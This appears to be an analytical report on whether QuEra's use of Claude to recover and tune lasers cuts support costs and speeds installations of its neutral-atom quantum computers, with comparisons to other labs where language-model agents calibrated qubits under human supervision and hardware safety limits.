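AIST, the research institute in Tsukuba, Japan, that also houses a QuEra machine, has published a more detailed record. *Demonstration of the nearly continuous operation of an 171Yb optical lattice clock* (Kobayashi, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2020) describes an atomic clock that ran mostly unattended for half a year. One of its lasers was a SolsTiS, a titanium-sapphire laser. When a reading went out of range, a computer emailed the operators, and the team later sorted these alerts by cause. Mode hops of the titanium-sapphire laser caused 11% of the interruptions, and mode hops of a diode laser caused another 9%.

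The titanium-sapphire laser lost its lock especially often during one 27-day stretch. The team partly fixed this by improving the error signal and cleaning the mirrors that guide the pump beam into the laser.

Earthquakes caused 6% of the interruptions, mostly by unlocking a diode laser that had no automatic relocking. The lasers that could relock by themselves withstood small earthquakes. The most frequent cause, at 26%, was noise from a drainage pump in the building. Some of the longest gaps came from broken laser diodes and an air conditioning shutdown, so even perfect relocking would have removed only part of the clock's lost time.

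### Travel, on-call staff and residents

QuEra's figure of 5 to 10 minutes counts only the time after the specialist begins work. If faults are spread evenly over the week, 76% of them fall outside a 40-hour working week. If each of those requires two hours of driving, recovery for the ten machines rises from 15 hours a month to 198, about as much as tuning. This assumes a specialist lives within an hour of every machine. If a customer is abroad, QuEra has to fly someone in, guide local staff remotely, or station someone there.

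QuEra has advertised jobs based at customer sites. The *Laser Systems Engineer (Japan)* would be the local lead for the Tsukuba machine's lasers and must spend more than 80% of working time at the site. The Harwell job has the same requirement, and QuEra prefers candidates for it who are comfortable working "under uptime pressure" and using their own judgment during incidents.

Like the Harwell post, the one in Japan covers much more than upkeep, including government-funded research. Under the assumptions above, the two jobs that Claude automated, recovery and tuning, take 21 hours a month per machine, or about 13% of a full-time post. But they require someone to be close by, which is a large part of why a site would need a resident at all.

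QuEra offers laser engineers in Boston a base salary of $128,000 to $208,000. The midpoint is about $81 an hour, before benefits and equity. At that rate, the 15 hours of recovery a month cost about $14,500 a year for all ten machines, and recovery and tuning together cost about $204,000. A resident engineer at each of ten sites would cost $1.7 million a year. If the recovery program lets QuEra do without residents, it saves far more than the cost of the recovery work itself.

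But lasers are only one reason to keep an expert near the machine. In *Quantum Scientist, Quantum Computing Services*, a job notice for Tsukuba, QuEra asks for a physicist with a PhD who will troubleshoot outages of the whole machine and is willing to be on call. The new employee would also spend time in Boston learning the system, and QuEra's reported minutes don't include that time. QuEra's *Quantum Calibration Engineer, Quantum Computing Services* describes people who write calibration software for machines at all its sites. If a site still needs an on-call physicist for other faults, automatic relocking reduces that person's night calls but doesn't eliminate the job.

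QuEra's competitors also pay for travelling experts. Quantinuum's *Deployment Physicist, Global On-premises Installation* role involves installing and servicing the company's Helios computers around the world, with extended travel.

Some labour will also shift to maintaining the automation, such as retesting the recovery program on each new laser. QuEra wants its laser engineers to help use AI agents and language models to reduce the work each machine needs, for example through autonomous laser locking.

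Tuning is less urgent than recovery, and an engineer could perhaps do it from another city. But tuning takes up most of the routine hours, and QuEra can't yet automate it without Claude.

### How much uptime is left to gain

Aquila's uptime is already above 99%, so it loses less than 88 hours a year, even if QuEra counts every hour of the year. Those hours include downtime from power cuts, vacuum problems and software faults as well as from the lasers. AWS's *Amazon Braket Pricing* lists an hour's reservation of Aquila at $2,500, so 88 hours are worth at most $220,000. The actual loss is smaller, since many jobs wait in the queue and run later.

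QuEra doesn't define the 99%, and Aquila hasn't always been open around the clock. QuEra's *Aquila, Our 256-qubit quantum Computer* lists regular hours from Tuesday afternoon to Thursday evening, with four one-hour breaks for calibration. That leaves 48 hours a week, which Aquila offered from August 2023 until QuEra raised the total to more than 100. If the 99% covers only 100 scheduled hours a week, the remaining 1% is 52 hours a year.

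Planned calibration took up 8% of the 48-hour schedule, compared with the 1% or less that unplanned faults may take. QuEra hasn't said whether laser tuning accounts for much of that calibration time, but if it does, faster tuning could free more machine time than faster recovery.

The uptime figure also gives a rough check on the assumed fault rate. If each severe fault stops Aquila for an hour while someone drives in and another 7.5 minutes for the repair, 88 hours of downtime a year would allow at most 78 such faults. That is 6.5 a month for the whole machine, about half of the twelve assumed above. Either severe faults are rarer on Aquila than assumed or QuEra's staff respond faster.

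Automatic recovery mainly saves labour on that machine, but at a customer's site it could also save a lot of machine time. A customer might run the computer day and night, with a specialist on site from nine to five on weekdays and nobody on call. With twelve severe faults a month, the computer would be idle for about 32 hours a week, or 19% of the time, and three quarters of those hours would fall at weekends. With one severe fault a month, it would be idle for about 3.4 hours a week, or 2% of the time. A program that relocks the laser in seconds would recover nearly all of this time.

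The clock in Tsukuba offers some evidence of how much night cover can matter. While Kobayashi and colleagues responded to every alert at once, the clock ran 93.9% of the time. When they no longer always responded at night, uptime over the next five campaigns ranged from 72.7% to 92.6%. But the broken diode, the air-conditioning shutdown and the drainage pump problem also occurred during those later campaigns, and uptime in the last one was almost as high as in the first.

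Other equipment has reached high uptime through quick automatic recovery. *88Sr+ optical clock with 7.9×10^-19 systematic uncertainty* (2025) describes a clock whose single strontium ion sometimes stops glowing, probably because a collision has set it moving too fast for the normal cooling. The system switches on stronger cooling light, which usually restores the glow within 10 seconds. The clock now runs with 99% uptime for days to weeks, until it loses the ion altogether, on average after 15 days.

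Computing centres can also compare QuEra's machines with other quantum computers. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-qubit superconducting computer at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich that ran for more than 100 days without human intervention in its calibration. Each recalibration took 40 or 100 minutes. The machine may still have needed staff for other work, and the team found backup power and cooling essential. Even so, this is a hard standard to meet for a computer whose lasers need a specialist.

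### Computations that last for days

Unlike a clock, a quantum computer usually can't resume its work after an interruption, and future computations may be long. *Defect-Aware Parallel Atom Reloading Protocol for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) cites an estimate that simulating FeMoco, the cluster of metal atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, would take four days of continuous operation. The estimate is for a superconducting computer, but according to the paper, useful computations on neutral atoms should take about as long.

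Neutral-atom machines can't do this yet, but they are getting closer. Harvard Gazette's *Clearing significant hurdle to quantum computing* reports that a Harvard-led team kept an array of more than 3,000 qubits running for over two hours by continually replacing lost atoms. The team had not yet used the method for computations, but Lukin said machines that run for days were now in sight.

Suppose a machine has N lasers that each lose their lock at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance that none of them fails during a run of T hours is

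$$P = e^{-N\lambda T}$$

The table gives this chance for twelve lasers.

| Losses per laser | 1-hour run | 24-hour run | 4-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a month | 85% | 2% | about 1 in 7 million |
| One a month | 98% | 67% | 21% |
| One a year | 99.9% | 97% | 88% |

The formula assumes that the lasers fail independently. When one event, such as a bumped table, unlocks several at once, the same number of losses per laser spoils fewer runs. In the extreme case, where all twelve always fail together once a month, a 24-hour run would survive 97% of the time instead of 67%. QuEra hasn't published how often the lasers in its machines fail, or how often they fail together.

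Every loss counts toward λ, including those that QuEra's older software could already fix in seconds. A machine can therefore have high uptime and still fail at long computations. If one of its lasers drops out once an hour and relocks within a second, its uptime is 99.97%, but a 24-hour run that needs all its lasers working throughout has almost no chance of finishing.

### Why a few seconds are too long

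To correct errors, the computer measures small groups of qubits over and over. Each round of measurements uses gates that need the laser. When the laser loses its lock, the rounds stop, but the qubits continue to pick up errors.

How long they can wait depends on their coherence time, T₂, the time over which a superposition fades. If it fades exponentially, the chance that a waiting qubit has a phase error after t seconds is

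$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-t/T_2}\right)$$

Taking 1% as the limit, the rule of thumb for errors per gate, a qubit can wait for only about a fiftieth of its coherence time. *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026), a review, lists the best coherence times so far:

| Atom | Coherence time | Longest wait with a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Rubidium | 1–2 s | 0.02–0.04 s |
| Caesium, in optical tweezers | 12.6 s | 0.25 s |
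| Caesium, in bottle traps | 16.6 s | 0.34 s |
| Strontium, in the nuclear spin | 40 s | 0.81 s |

Claude's program takes at least 0.9 seconds to fix the easiest faults, which is too long even for the strontium record. The hardest faults take up to 14 seconds. Aquila uses rubidium, and a rubidium qubit with a coherence time of two seconds loses 99.9% of its coherence in 14 seconds.

The times in the table also depend on dynamical decoupling, a series of pulses that flips the qubits so that slow disturbances cancel out. Without it, rubidium's best time in the review is 45 milliseconds. If the failed laser supplies these pulses, the qubits have even less time.

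A relocking system as fast as the one at ETH Zurich could in principle save a run on caesium or strontium, though not after a large mode hop.

The atoms stay in place much longer than their quantum states last. *A cryogenic neutral-atom platform with full optical access and 2-hour trap lifetime* (2026) describes one new design. With a two-hour lifetime, the machine would lose about 0.2% of its atoms during a 14-second outage. Fast recovery may therefore save a run if the failed laser only supplies replacement atoms and the computer can do without new ones for a few seconds. It can't save a run if the failed laser is needed for gates.

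### QuEra's "Laser Error Rate"

QuEra uses the phrase "two LERs" for the two ways a long computation can fail. The first is the logical error rate, the rate at which errors get past the error correction. The second is what it calls the Laser Error Rate. QuEra argues that a failed result looks the same to a customer whichever one caused it.

Better error correction won't help long computations much if laser failures end most runs. Suppose logical errors alone would spoil 1% of four-day runs. With twelve lasers that each fail once a month, 80% of the runs would fail. Reducing the logical errors tenfold would barely change that figure.

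But faster recovery wouldn't lower the Laser Error Rate if the rate is the chance that a laser spoils a run, although QuEra says fast, verified recovery is how it will keep the rate down. QuEra gives no formula, but the natural one is 1 − e^(−NλT), where N is the number of lasers, λ is the rate of losses per laser and T is the length of the run. Recovery time isn't in this formula, so the rate falls only with fewer lasers, fewer losses per laser or shorter runs.

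Recovery time does affect how soon the computer can try again. If every loss sends the run back to the beginning and costs R hours before the restart, the average time needed to complete a run of T hours is

$$E = \left(\frac{1}{N\lambda} + R\right)\left(e^{N\lambda T} - 1\right)$$

For a four-day run on twelve lasers, this gives:

| Losses per laser | Delay before restart | Average time to finish |
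|---|---|---|
| One a month | 1 hour | 238 hours |
| One a month | 12 seconds | 234 hours |
| One every two months | 1 hour | 147 hours |
| One every ten months | 1 hour | 104 hours |

Cutting the delay from an hour to seconds saves four hours, while halving the number of losses saves 91 hours. The testbed's lock stopped dropping after Claude's tuning, so for long computations the tuning may be more valuable than Claude's recovery program.

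The recovery program would still help at a site where a failed laser stays down until Monday morning, because it would save far more than an hour each time.

Programmers can also split some long jobs into shorter runs. A quantum computer can't save a copy of an unknown quantum state and resume from it after a crash, as an ordinary computer can with work saved to disk, but it can save measurement results. If a 96-hour job is split into 96 separate one-hour runs, a laser loss spoils only the current run, and the job takes about 97 hours on average even with one loss per laser a month. Laser losses are a serious problem only for algorithms that have to preserve one quantum state throughout.

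For those, the lasers have to become very reliable. A four-day run on twelve lasers has a 90% chance of finishing without a lost lock only if each laser loses its lock no more than about once every 15 months. QuEra tested the tuned lock for 19 hours on one laser. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, QuEra would have to run twelve lasers for about 16 weeks without a single loss.

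## Whether laser upkeep limits how many machines can be installed

QuEra's claim that the laser work will speed up deployments is an argument about labour:

1. Each generation of machine contains more lasers.
2. Few people can recover and tune them.
3. Customers' sites are far from those people.
4. Therefore the supply of specialists limits how many machines QuEra can install and support.

If this is right, automating the upkeep raises the limit, but that speeds up installations only if QuEra has reached the limit or soon will. If QuEra is instead short of orders or parts, freeing its specialists won't put more machines into computing centres.

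### Where the machines are

QuEra has one well-documented installation at a customer's site, the AIST institute in Tsukuba. QuEra (2024) announced the 6.5 billion yen (about $41 million) contract on 30 April 2024. insideHPC's *QuEra Installs Quantum System in Japan* (2025) reported on 28 May 2025, 13 months later, that the machine had been installed, and called it QuEra's first outside its own laboratories. The gate-based machine stands beside a supercomputer with NVIDIA processors.

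Accounts of QuEra's machine at Harwell conflict. *Quantum computing testbeds*, from Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC), describes a £30 million programme in which seven companies, including QuEra, build prototypes for the centre, due by March 2025. In the NQCC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the centre's director wrote that all seven partners were operational. But a month later, Physics World's *Quantum cluster targets business growth* (2025), an article sponsored by the NQCC, reported that QuEra's British team had moved into its own building at Harwell in June and had since started to build the company's most powerful computer there. The NQCC's list of news about the programme includes deliveries by several other makers but none by QuEra.

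QuEra may have delivered a small prototype and may now be building a larger machine. Either way, a computer running in a building full of QuEra's own engineers is little evidence of how one would run without them.

QuEra also has a $4 million partnership to build a testbed in Albuquerque, according to the University of New Mexico's *Roadrunner Venture Studios says QuEra will anchor its Downtown Albuquerque quantum lab* (2026).

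The next large machine is Libra, which AWS plans to offer on Amazon Braket by 2028. *QuEra Announces 2028 Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computer and Expanded Multi-Year Strategic Collaboration* (Rehman, 2026) gives its planned size as more than 256 logical qubits. A successor with more than 1,000 logical qubits should follow in 2028 or 2029, and QuEra intends to use it in-house at first (QuEra, 2026).

QuEra is working with the computer maker HPE to serve computing centres that want their own machine. The Quantum Insider's *HPE Advances Quantum Computing at Scale with Expanded Industry Collaborations* (2026) lists QuEra among eight companies that will contribute to HPE's platform for combining quantum computers with supercomputers. QuEra has already tested some of this integration. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra to Showcase Quantum Integration at SC25* (2025) describes a small Dell cluster running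 beside QuEra's systems in Boston. But QuEra named no buyer for another on-site machine in its announcements of June and August 2026.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is plausible, but QuEra hasn't published how many lasers its machines contain. Libra's successor is to have more than 20,000 physical qubits, nearly 80 times as many as Aquila. If it kept Aquila's ratio of traps to qubits, it would need about 47,000 traps, and therefore more trapping lasers or stronger ones. But trapping lasers rarely need tuning, and one gate laser can serve many atoms, so the number of lasers that need a specialist may grow much more slowly than the number of qubits.

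Some evidence suggests that specialists are scarce. At Atom Computing, another maker of neutral-atom machines, the founder, the director of quantum engineering and the quantum engineering manager all came from JILA, a physics institute in Colorado, according to its magazine, *Light Matter* (2025). QuEra says that knowledge of how to run these lasers has passed from student to student for more than twenty years.

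Still, QuEra doubled its workforce in one year, so it can hire, although it didn't say how many of the new employees were laser specialists (QuEra, 2025). Some laser work also needs more common skills. For one post in laser operations, QuEra asked for a bachelor's degree and experience with tasks such as aligning optical fibres and returning faulty parts to suppliers, neither of which Claude's program does.

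The distance matters for Tsukuba, but many customers don't need a machine nearby. Aquila's users reach it through Amazon's cloud, and Libra's will too. Under a 2024 agreement described in The Quantum Insider's *AIST and QuEra Build On Collaboration With Quantum-HPC Cloud Platform*, QuEra also provides a cloud platform for remote access to the Tsukuba machine. A shortage of specialists could therefore limit the number of sites much more than the number of customers.

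The premises are mostly reasonable, but they describe a limit QuEra would reach with a larger fleet. QuEra has not reported turning down an order or delaying an installation because it lacked laser specialists.

### What else an installation needs

| Requirement | What it involves | Does the laser result help? |
|---|---|---|
| Building and shipping | Parts from suppliers, assembly, tests | Slightly, by shortening laser tests |
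| Site preparation | Power, network, safety, security | No |
| Atom loading | Cooling light, magnetic fields, vacuum | Only if QuEra adapts the program to the cooling lasers |
| Trap alignment | Hundreds of evenly bright spots in the right places | No |
| Gates | Frequency, power, timing and aim of the light | Partly, with the frequency |
| Readout | Camera focus, and the brightness that counts as an atom | No, apart from that laser's frequency |
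| Error correction | Better gates, more qubits, fast decoding | Partly, through quieter light |
| Buyers | Money, and problems worth solving | Indirectly, through cheaper and more dependable operation |

Manufacturing takes a good part of the time. The 13 months in Tsukuba are close to the expected wait for an IonQ machine that a Florida university signed for in September 2026 and expects in late 2027 (Baro, 2026, *Miami’s first quantum computer coming to FIU*). QuEra raised more than $230 million in 2025, partly to expand manufacturing, and joined a Japanese government project to secure supplies of optical and vacuum parts. It also advertised for a laser engineer in Albuquerque whose main task is to work with suppliers and QuEra's teams on testing laser subsystems as the machines grow.

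Site preparation varies with the type of computer. The Japanese research institute RIKEN designed a special facility for its Quantinuum machine, according to its *New quantum computer on the Wako campus* (2025). QuEra's machines should be easier to house, since they work at room temperature, fit into a garage and draw about 10 kilowatts, according to the University of New Mexico. They still need ordinary preparations, such as the network infrastructure, safety protocols and security that Data Center Dynamics mentions for a neutral-atom machine at Harwell.

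Calibrating the gates shows why a good lock isn't enough. A laser can have exactly the right frequency and still flip a qubit by the wrong amount, because the rate of the flip also depends on the light's intensity. Aquila uses two beams to drive its atoms, and the rate Ω is proportional to the square root of the product of their intensities. If a mirror shifts and one beam becomes 10% dimmer at the atoms, Ω falls by about 5%. A pulse of the old length then leaves the qubit in the wrong state with a probability of

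$$p = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\times 0.051\right) \approx 0.65\%$$

That is more than half of the roughly 1% that error correction can tolerate. Neither the cavity signal nor the wavemeter would show it, so someone has to measure it with the atoms and adjust the pulse or the mirror.

Error correction is further from being finished. Libra's planned error rate is one in a million. If this applies to each logical operation, a program of a million operations has a

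$$(1-10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 37\%$$

chance of running without a logical error. Lasers may matter less at this size. If an operation takes a millisecond, a million of them take at most 17 minutes, and twelve lasers that each lose their lock once a month would spoil only about 0.5% of such runs. QuEra expects programs on Libra to last hours or days, which would imply slower operations or many repetitions.

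Dependable laser locks matter much more for the successor, because a billion operations in sequence would take almost 12 days and only about 1% of runs would finish without a laser failure. Running many operations at once would shorten the runs, but QuEra also has to use fewer physical qubits per logical qubit and build decoders (programs that work out which errors have occurred) fast enough to keep up with the machine.

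Buyers also have reasons to wait. AWS warns that the first error-corrected devices will have limited capacity and that customers will need experts' help to adapt their applications. QuEra is asking companies and governments to propose problems for its future machines, and says that preparing a problem takes several years. In a job notice, *Sr Technical Product Manager*, QuEra describes its Gemini line as an early-stage product whose maturity and stability are "paramount". *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DARPA, the US defence research agency, is still examining whether various makers' designs can lead to a useful computer by 2033.

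Some centres buy quantum computers anyway. IQM, a Finnish maker of superconducting quantum computers, had sold 23 systems by June 2026 (IQM, 2026). This gives some support to QuEra's argument, because IQM's qubits don't depend on locked lasers, and customers may prefer machines that need less expert care. But price, performance and when each company began selling could explain the difference in sales just as well.

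### How another neutral-atom machine reached Harwell

Infleqtion, an American company that also uses neutral atoms, installed a quantum computer at the NQCC without Claude's program. The Quantum Insider's *Infleqtion Installs First Quantum Computer at NQCC* (2024) reports that Infleqtion was the first company in the testbed programme to deliver hardware. By July 2024, it had installed the main lasers, optics, vacuum system and electronics and measured their performance on site, according to Photonics Media's *Infleqtion Installs Quantum Computer in U.K* (2024).

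Much of the work came after the lasers were in place. NQCC's *In the news* dates the delivery of Infleqtion's operational 100-qubit system to March 2026, 20 months later. The machine was already running in some form in 2025, when Infleqtion won another £2.2 million to make its gates 10 to 100 times faster, so part of that time went into improvements. Nobody has published how much of the 20 months went into laser upkeep.

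Infleqtion's British branch works on the machine with nearby research institutes such as the National Physical Laboratory. QuEra similarly has a local team and its own building at Harwell. Because their other specialists are far away, both companies employ some near the machine. This is expensive and may not extend to dozens of sites, but it has been enough for the first few. Infleqtion hasn't published its repair times or staffing, so it isn't possible to say whether its lasers need less care than QuEra's.

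Better hardware could also reduce the need for specialists. The NQCC's laboratory for trapped ions, another kind of atomic qubit, has developed laser modules that fit into a standard equipment rack. If a module fails, for example because a part has worn out, a technician could in principle swap it and send the faulty one to an expert elsewhere.

### Cheaper support, faster commissioning or more machines

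"Speed up deployments" could mean any of these, and the evidence differs for each.

Cheaper support is the best supported. Suppose QuEra has five specialists who can each spend 80 hours a month on recovery and tuning. Using the fault rates, repair times and two-hour drives assumed earlier, they could support this many machines:

| Arrangement | Hours per machine each month | Machines |
|---|---|---|
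| A resident at each site | A whole post | 5 |
| Specialists drive out to faults after hours | 39 | 10 |
| Automatic recovery, tuning by hand | 19.5 | 20 |
| Automatic recovery and tuning | Close to zero | Other work sets the limit |

Automatic recovery would double the number of machines that can be installed if specialists now drive to sites to fix faults, and quadruple it if every site now has a resident specialist. The fourfold gain requires that the resident has no other essential duties and that someone can tune the lasers remotely or on scheduled visits. The posts at Tsukuba and Harwell include other duties, so the real gain is probably smaller.

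It is also small compared with the price of a machine. At the salary assumed earlier, a resident laser engineer costs about $840,000 over five years, or 2% of the $41 million Tsukuba contract. A centre that can afford the computer usually won't decide against it because of that cost, although it might if QuEra couldn't find anyone for the post.

The overnight run at a second wavelength is some evidence that commissioning could be faster. If QuEra used to spend three weeks on each of the two wavelengths that drive its gates, one after the other, doing each overnight would save almost six weeks, or about a tenth of the time between contract and installation in Tsukuba. But if engineers tuned the lasers while others were still building the vacuum system, the installation would happen no sooner. QuEra also has not yet shown the same speed on a newly delivered laser in a customer's building.

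There is little evidence that automating laser upkeep would let QuEra install more machines now. The company has one clear on-site installation, another machine under construction and a main product due in 2028, so it probably isn't waiting for laser specialists. Upkeep is more likely to limit installations if QuEra sells ten or twenty machines with tightly locked lasers, because hiring and training specialists might then take longer than building the machines. Automating the upkeep before that happens is a sensible way to prevent the delay.

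Takuya Kitagawa, QuEra's president, said the company was making it "far easier and cheaper" to keep its computers running at their best. That claim is more modest than the announcement's title, and the pilot supports it much better than it supports a faster rollout.

### From the testbed to machines in service

In August, QuEra wrote that the recovery program was "headed for live machines next", and that its engineers would then package the tuning procedure as a standalone tool. By early December 2026, it had not announced doing either. Its later announcements were about other projects. In November it joined a $12 million Harvard-led project to design error correction with AI (QuEra, 2026), and in December it signed a memorandum with the Japanese company NEC to explore a possible study of industrial uses (QuEra, 2026).

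The claim about deployments is still supported only by results from one testbed, as it was in August. The lack of news since then doesn't mean the work has stalled. Three months is a short time for changing the software of a machine that customers depend on, and companies don't announce every update.

A cautious first step would be to let the program monitor a live laser without controlling it. During each fault, it would read the instruments and record what it would have done, while a specialist made the repair. Engineers could then compare the program's proposed actions with the specialist's before giving it control of one laser, and later of others. To support its claim, QuEra would need to publish how many lasers in service use the program, how often they fail, and how many of those failures still require a person.

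### Plans for the rest of the machine

QuEra expects the same approach to work for other parts of its computers that are precise, fragile and dependent on experts. In June, before the August announcement, it was already advertising for someone to lead the use of AI in operating its machines. The job post, *AI for Quantum Operations Lead* (2026), covers calibration, analyzing atom images, predicting drift, finding the causes of faults and recommending repairs. One measure of success is getting the first limited AI pilots into calibration or readout, so QuEra apparently had none in regular use there at the time.

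The notice also limits AI to proposing or ranking actions, or optimizing within set bounds. Conventional software keeps control of timing, hardware limits and safety, and can undo a change. The recovery program fits this division easily because it is conventional software, while the tuning procedure fits only as an optimization within set bounds.

QuEra applies similar caution to AI that writes its control software. *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* (QuEra, 2026) describes instructions stored beside the code, which become stricter for parts closer to the hardware. An agent has to show which tests it ran and what failed, and certain actions need a person's approval. QuEra wants to avoid changes that look reasonable but that nobody has checked against the real machine.

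How well the laser method transfers depends on how quickly an agent can test an idea. Atom loading looks promising because an agent could change the cooling light or a magnetic field, take a few pictures and count the atoms, all within seconds. The count gives a clear score, and a bad setting usually loses only some atoms.

Gates are harder to tune because good ones rarely fail. To distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 0.4% with reasonable confidence, an agent would have to observe roughly 36,000 gates at each setting. A pulse that acts on 30 pairs of atoms at once would provide that many in 1,200 runs, which take two minutes at ten runs a second. A search with 12,500 evaluations, as many as in Claude's laser tuning, would then take 17 days. Repeating the gate several times within each run would make small errors add up and shorten the search.

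Those experiments also need atoms, traps, a camera and several working lasers, so the agent needs most of a quantum computer to run them. QuEra would have to build a second machine for them or use machine time that would otherwise go to customers.

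## What other laboratories found when language models ran their equipment

QuEra wants to extend its method from the lasers to the rest of the computer. Other laboratories have let language models calibrate qubits, plan runs on finished quantum computers and pipette liquids. The agents did best when each measurement gave a clear result, and their mistakes suggest which jobs would be harder to hand over to an agent.

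### Calibrating qubits with clear signals

Cao and colleagues' agent system, which matched experts in quantum calibration, operated a superconducting processor at Oxford, whose qubits are small electrical circuits that work near absolute zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents for self-driving laboratories applied to quantum computing* (2024), describes some agents that supply the laboratory's knowledge, such as how to run a measurement or analyse its result, and others that break a procedure into stages and use each result to choose the next stage. The system ran for hours by itself and produced entangled states as well as human scientists did. But as Wang, Qi and colleagues point out in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), it relied on measurement routines that people had written.

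A group at MIT gave its agent more freedom. *Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol calibrated a superconducting chip that nobody had measured before. The agent could operate the laboratory's measurement software, inspect the data and plots, and write its own analysis. The MIT researchers ran the experiments, and OpenAI's staff advised on the setup and commented on the paper.

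The chip had six qubits, each coupled to a resonator, a second circuit whose frequency shifts slightly with the qubit's state. Researchers read a qubit by sending a pulse to its resonator, so the agent had to find the resonators first:

1. It swept the frequency of the pulse and looked for dips in the returning signal. It picked out six small, evenly spaced dips between 7.29 and 7.75 gigahertz, although the background varied much more than the dips did.
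2. It raised the power of the pulse. A strong pulse also excites the qubit, which shifts the resonator's frequency. All six dips shifted, so they came from resonators and not from noise.
3. It measured each dip again at a suitable power and saved the frequency for later measurements.

The agent then made 40 standard measurements on the four qubits with fixed frequencies, including the pulse strength needed to flip a qubit and how long a superposition lasts. Researchers stepped in to improve only four of the 40. If the measurements were independent, the true share that needs help could be anywhere from 3% to 24%, but each qubit's later measurements build on its earlier ones.

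Preparing the agent took several months. For each type of measurement, the researchers wrote instructions with template code, the calibrations that must come first, common physical causes of failure, and sample plots of good and bad results. An experienced researcher can characterize a set of fixed-frequency qubits in about a day, and agents usually take longer than experts. The preparation saves researchers time overall only if they use the agent on many chips. If the preparation took 60 working days and the agent saved a researcher one day per chip, MIT would recover that time after 60 chips.

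MIT makes such chips in large numbers and now routinely uses agents to measure them. In OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (2026), Yankelevich describes leaving agents to take measurements overnight and checking on them by phone.

At Duke University, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code from scratch to control a qubit. The qubit was a calcium ion, a charged atom held in place by electric fields, with a charged molecule trapped beside it. The agent received a short request for each of five stages, along with details such as the power and alignment of the lasers. It had to cool the ion, find the qubit's frequency, remove most of the remaining vibration, drive the qubit between 0 and 1, and measure how long a superposition lasted.

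The agent needed no further advice for four stages. When it tried to remove the vibration, its results were too scattered to guide the search, so an operator told it to take more data and fit whole peaks instead of single points. The operator also asked for a faster procedure, and the agent rewrote the cooling to take 19 milliseconds instead of 80. The two modes of vibration ended with averages of 0.20 and 0.45 quanta, close to the minimum of zero. Wang, Qi and colleagues plan to compare these routines with the laboratory's hand-written ones.

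The team also connected the system to an ion-trap machine at the University of Maryland. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* lists both machines as live experiments, but the Maryland run had no signal from an ion. That run tested whether the software could operate the hardware, and the agent did not calibrate any qubits.

In both places, each script first ran in a simulator that checked its commands against the operators' limits. Scripts that stayed within the limits could then run without approval, but a person had to approve sensitive actions such as switching off the trap's field, which would lose the ions. The agent had no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

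The simulator assumes one fixed result for every measurement, so its checks are reliable only for scripts whose commands don't depend on the readings. They wouldn't be reliable for QuEra's recovery program, whose movements depend on instrument readings. MHS avoids this problem by checking each command when the program sends it.

### Weak signals and searches that stall

MIT's agent had much more trouble with a qubit whose frequency changes with a magnetic field. To map the change, it had to set the field, sweep a pulse across a range of frequencies to find the qubit, and repeat this at many field values. The qubit's signal was faint over much of the range.

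At first the agent recorded only noise. It then found the curve near the qubit's highest frequency, but stopped after several more scans because it judged the signal too weak for a good fit. A researcher told it to cover a wider range of fields and suggested better settings. The agent made a finer scan and wrongly accepted it. It searched more widely and traced the curve properly only after the researcher pointed out that the qubit had probably moved outside the scanned frequencies at stronger fields.

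Accepting that scan was like accepting a lock on the wrong mode, because the result looked plausible but was wrong. QuEra's program can catch a wrong lock by reading the wavelength, but the MIT agent had no separate instrument to measure the qubit's true frequency. Even the final scan contains a crossing line and an asymmetry that the researchers can't explain.

The Duke agent got stuck for a different reason. It was trying to cancel magnetic noise from the 60-hertz mains supply by driving a coil with an opposing signal. The noise also contains multiples of 60 hertz, and the coil and its amplifier shift each of these by a different amount. The agent adjusted only the strength and timing of the whole signal, which helped at first but could not cancel every frequency.

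Suppose the equipment shifts the 60-hertz part by 10 degrees of its cycle and the 180-hertz part by 50 degrees. A change in timing that corrects the first by 10 degrees corrects the second by 30, leaving it 20 degrees out. A cancelling signal of the right strength but with a phase error φ leaves this fraction of the noise:

$$2\sin\!\left(\frac{\varphi}{2}\right) = 2\sin(10^\circ) \approx 0.35$$

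So about a third of the 180-hertz noise would remain, however finely the agent adjusted the timing around that point. Correcting each frequency separately solved the problem, but the agent repeatedly declared the search "converged" and an operator had to redirect it. With the separate corrections, the qubit stayed coherent for about 1.5 milliseconds. Before, its signal had collapsed after 0.18 milliseconds. Starting every measurement at the same point in the mains cycle, without the coil, worked equally well.

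Wang, Qi and colleagues later asked the same model the unsolved questions in fresh conversations, and it answered them correctly. They conclude that the model had the knowledge but that its long record of earlier attempts kept it on the same approach. This is plausible, but a well-posed question supplies part of the answer. For example, a question about how to correct each frequency separately reveals that separate corrections are needed. The team also acknowledges that its explanation is based on a single campaign.

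QuEra used fresh instances of Claude for each role in its recovery work, which is close to the regular resets the Duke team recommends. QuEra's laser specialist still had to stop some mistaken ideas, so resets don't replace an expert who can recognize that the whole approach is wrong.

### Runs that worked but measured the wrong thing

Pasqal, a French company that also builds neutral-atom computers, used Claude to plan and run experiments on two of its finished machines. *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows* (Dalyac, Dauphin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a published paper or patent into settings for the atoms and lasers. The agent simulates every experiment before running it, once under ideal conditions and once with the machine's noise. A researcher sets the goal, reviews the plan and interprets the results.

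In one test, the researchers asked for a pattern with every third atom in the Rydberg state, which they knew the machine couldn't produce. The agent worked out that the experiment would take longer than the machine allowed, and that a pattern of every second atom was feasible. It had jobs running in less than an hour, after three messages from the researchers. The results matched a 2019 experiment to within statistical error. The researchers had suggested arranging the atoms in a ring to avoid edge effects, and using a second, larger machine.

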